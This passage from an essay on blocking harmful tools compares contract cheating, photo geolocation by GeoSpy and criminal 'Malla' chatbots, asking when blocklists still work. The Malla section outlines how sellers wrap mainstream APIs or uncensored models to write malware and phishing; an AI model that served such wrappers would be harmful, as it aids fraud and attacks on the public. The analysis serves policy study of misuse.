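If ChatGPT had replaced paid essay writers, universities should have found less contract cheating and more misuse of AI, as the University of New South Wales did. Its cases of AI misuse rose from 166 in 2023 to 530 in 2024 (UNSW, 2025), while its contract-cheating cases fell by 43% (Noise at UNSW, *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*).

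At Deakin University, contract-cheating cases rose from 969 to 1,179 over the same period. Deakin's *Student Academic Integrity* attributes the increase to better detection. However, Deakin files much of its AI misuse under contract cheating, and 427 of the 2024 cases involved AI, leaving 752 that did not. If fewer than 217 of the 2023 cases involved AI, then contract cheating without AI fell at Deakin too. The two universities may therefore differ less than their totals suggest, though both can count only the students they catch.

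Universities have responded mainly by changing what they ask students to do. In the British survey, 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly because of AI. Supervised exams are one way to keep AI assistants out, but some sellers now offer help inside the exam room. The student wears a hidden camera and an earpiece, and someone outside supplies the answers. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026) reports that hidden cameras leaked material from ten subjects at the University of Sydney in June.

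Powers writes that a reporter posing as a student was quoted 3,000 to 5,000 yuan (about A$626 to A$1,044) to rent the equipment. Few people would pay that for an essay that ChatGPT can write. Dedicated nudifiers seem to have kept their customers in a similar way, by selling what most assistants refuse to make. Students cheated in exams long before ChatGPT, however, and there is no proof that AI pushed the essay sellers towards exams.

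### Finding where a photo was taken

Social networks often remove the location data that phones attach to photos, but this protects users only from people who rely on that data. GeoSpy, a tool from the Boston company Graylark Technologies, estimates the location from the picture itself, using clues such as vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings.

GeoSpy began as a side project that the engineer Dan Heinen built with his brothers and shared on Reddit in about 2023. The public could use it for months, and some people asked for help with stalking particular women. Heinen pushed back against these requests, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, and the company closed public access after the outlet contacted him. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reported the closure in January 2025. Police could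 still get access, and 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reports that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department both bought it.

The restriction was easy to impose because GeoSpy ran on its maker's servers, whereas DeepNude's makers had let people download copies before they withdrew the program. But closing GeoSpy to the public couldn't keep the capability from people for long. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could reason about images, and users were soon asking it where photos had been taken.

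A specialised tool may still be better at geolocation. In August 2025, Heinen told Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, that using a general language model for this was "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". Heinen sells a specialised tool, so he isn't a neutral judge, and his comparison doesn't test accuracy or show which requests an assistant will refuse. A stalker who already knows which town a woman lives in may also need only a rough guess at the neighbourhood.

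It would be difficult to write a good refusal rule for photo geolocation. Someone who asks where a photo was taken may be a stalker, a journalist checking a war video or a man sorting his late father's holiday pictures, and all three can use the same words. Refusing to identify any place would remove a useful and mostly harmless function, whereas refusing to make nudes of anyone inconveniences few people. An assistant could be more cautious with photos of a person outside a house, but that would also affect the holiday pictures.

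Nobody seems to have counted how much stalking GeoSpy enabled, so we have no baseline for judging whether the closure reduced it. The case shows that a company can restrict its own tool quickly, but that other companies' general models can soon offer something similar.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminal chatbots have a different history. General models came first, and sellers then built narrow products on top of them. *Malla* (2024) studies these services, which it also calls Malla. The services offer to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. A buyer finds a listing, pays at the seller's storefront, and then uses the service through a web page or an API.

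*Malla* describes two ways to supply such a service. The seller can misuse the public API of a mainstream model, or run an "uncensored" model that doesn't refuse. Either way, the product is a wrapper, like many nudifiers, and the seller can easily rename it.

The difference matters more to the companies that might stop the sellers. If the service uses a mainstream API, the model's provider receives every request and can close the seller's account, which could disable several storefronts at once if they share it. A seller with an uncensored open-weight model doesn't depend on such a provider, which leaves the marketplace, the web host and the payment company as the companies that could stop the seller.

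A buyer can also skip the seller and download one of the many models on Hugging Face that don't refuse requests. Anthropic's self-assessment check of Claude suggests that others misuse mainstream assistants directly, though misuse covers more than crime.

None of this shows whether closing a criminal chatbot reduces crime. To find out, researchers would have to count attacks before and after the closure, as they did when police seized the booters, and work out which attacks had involved AI. They usually can't tell from a phishing email who or what wrote it. The case is good evidence of how little it takes to wrap a general model, but we can't conclude much from it about blocking.

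### The three conditions compared

A blocklist works only if its target has a stable name, is used mostly for harm and has few alternative sources. The table applies these conditions to the narrow tools and the general ones. It also includes piracy sites, which general models haven't replaced.

| Target | Stable name | Mostly harmful use | Few sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid essay sites | Partly: sellers can change address | Yes | No: TEQSA has blocked 475 |
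| Assistant that writes essays | Yes | No | No |
| GeoSpy, when public | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Assistant that locates photos | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal chatbot | No: renaming is cheap | Yes | No |
| General model behind a criminal chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Piracy sites | Partly: copies appear at new addresses | Yes | No, but courts can block dozens at once |

ChatGPT's name is far more stable than an essay seller's, and its address is easier to block. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than getting essays written, and a block would stop those uses too. In this respect, essays follow the same pattern as fake nudes. GeoSpy is a poor example of a narrow, harmful tool becoming general, because it had many legitimate uses from the start.

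The cases differ more in what people can do once blocking stops working. A university sets the assignment and marks the result, so it can ask the student to explain an essay in person. A company can scan incoming email for dangerous links, whatever program wrote it. A woman whose stalker has found her street may not know until he arrives. Acting on conduct after the fact helps her much less, so the assistant's own safeguards matter more, even though they are hard to design.

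### Where narrow blocking still works

There is still a good case for using domain blocking against film piracy. The evidence from Britain's large round of blocks in 2014 is old, but general-purpose models haven't removed the reason those blocks worked. Someone who wants to watch a particular new film won't be satisfied with a different one generated by a model, so a person or company still has to host a copy at an address that users can find.

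The lists of phishing pages that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend have a similar advantage. A criminal can use any model to write the email and design the page, but the page still needs an address where victims can enter their passwords. AI may help criminals make new pages faster, so the people who maintain the lists have to keep up, but they don't have to identify the model.
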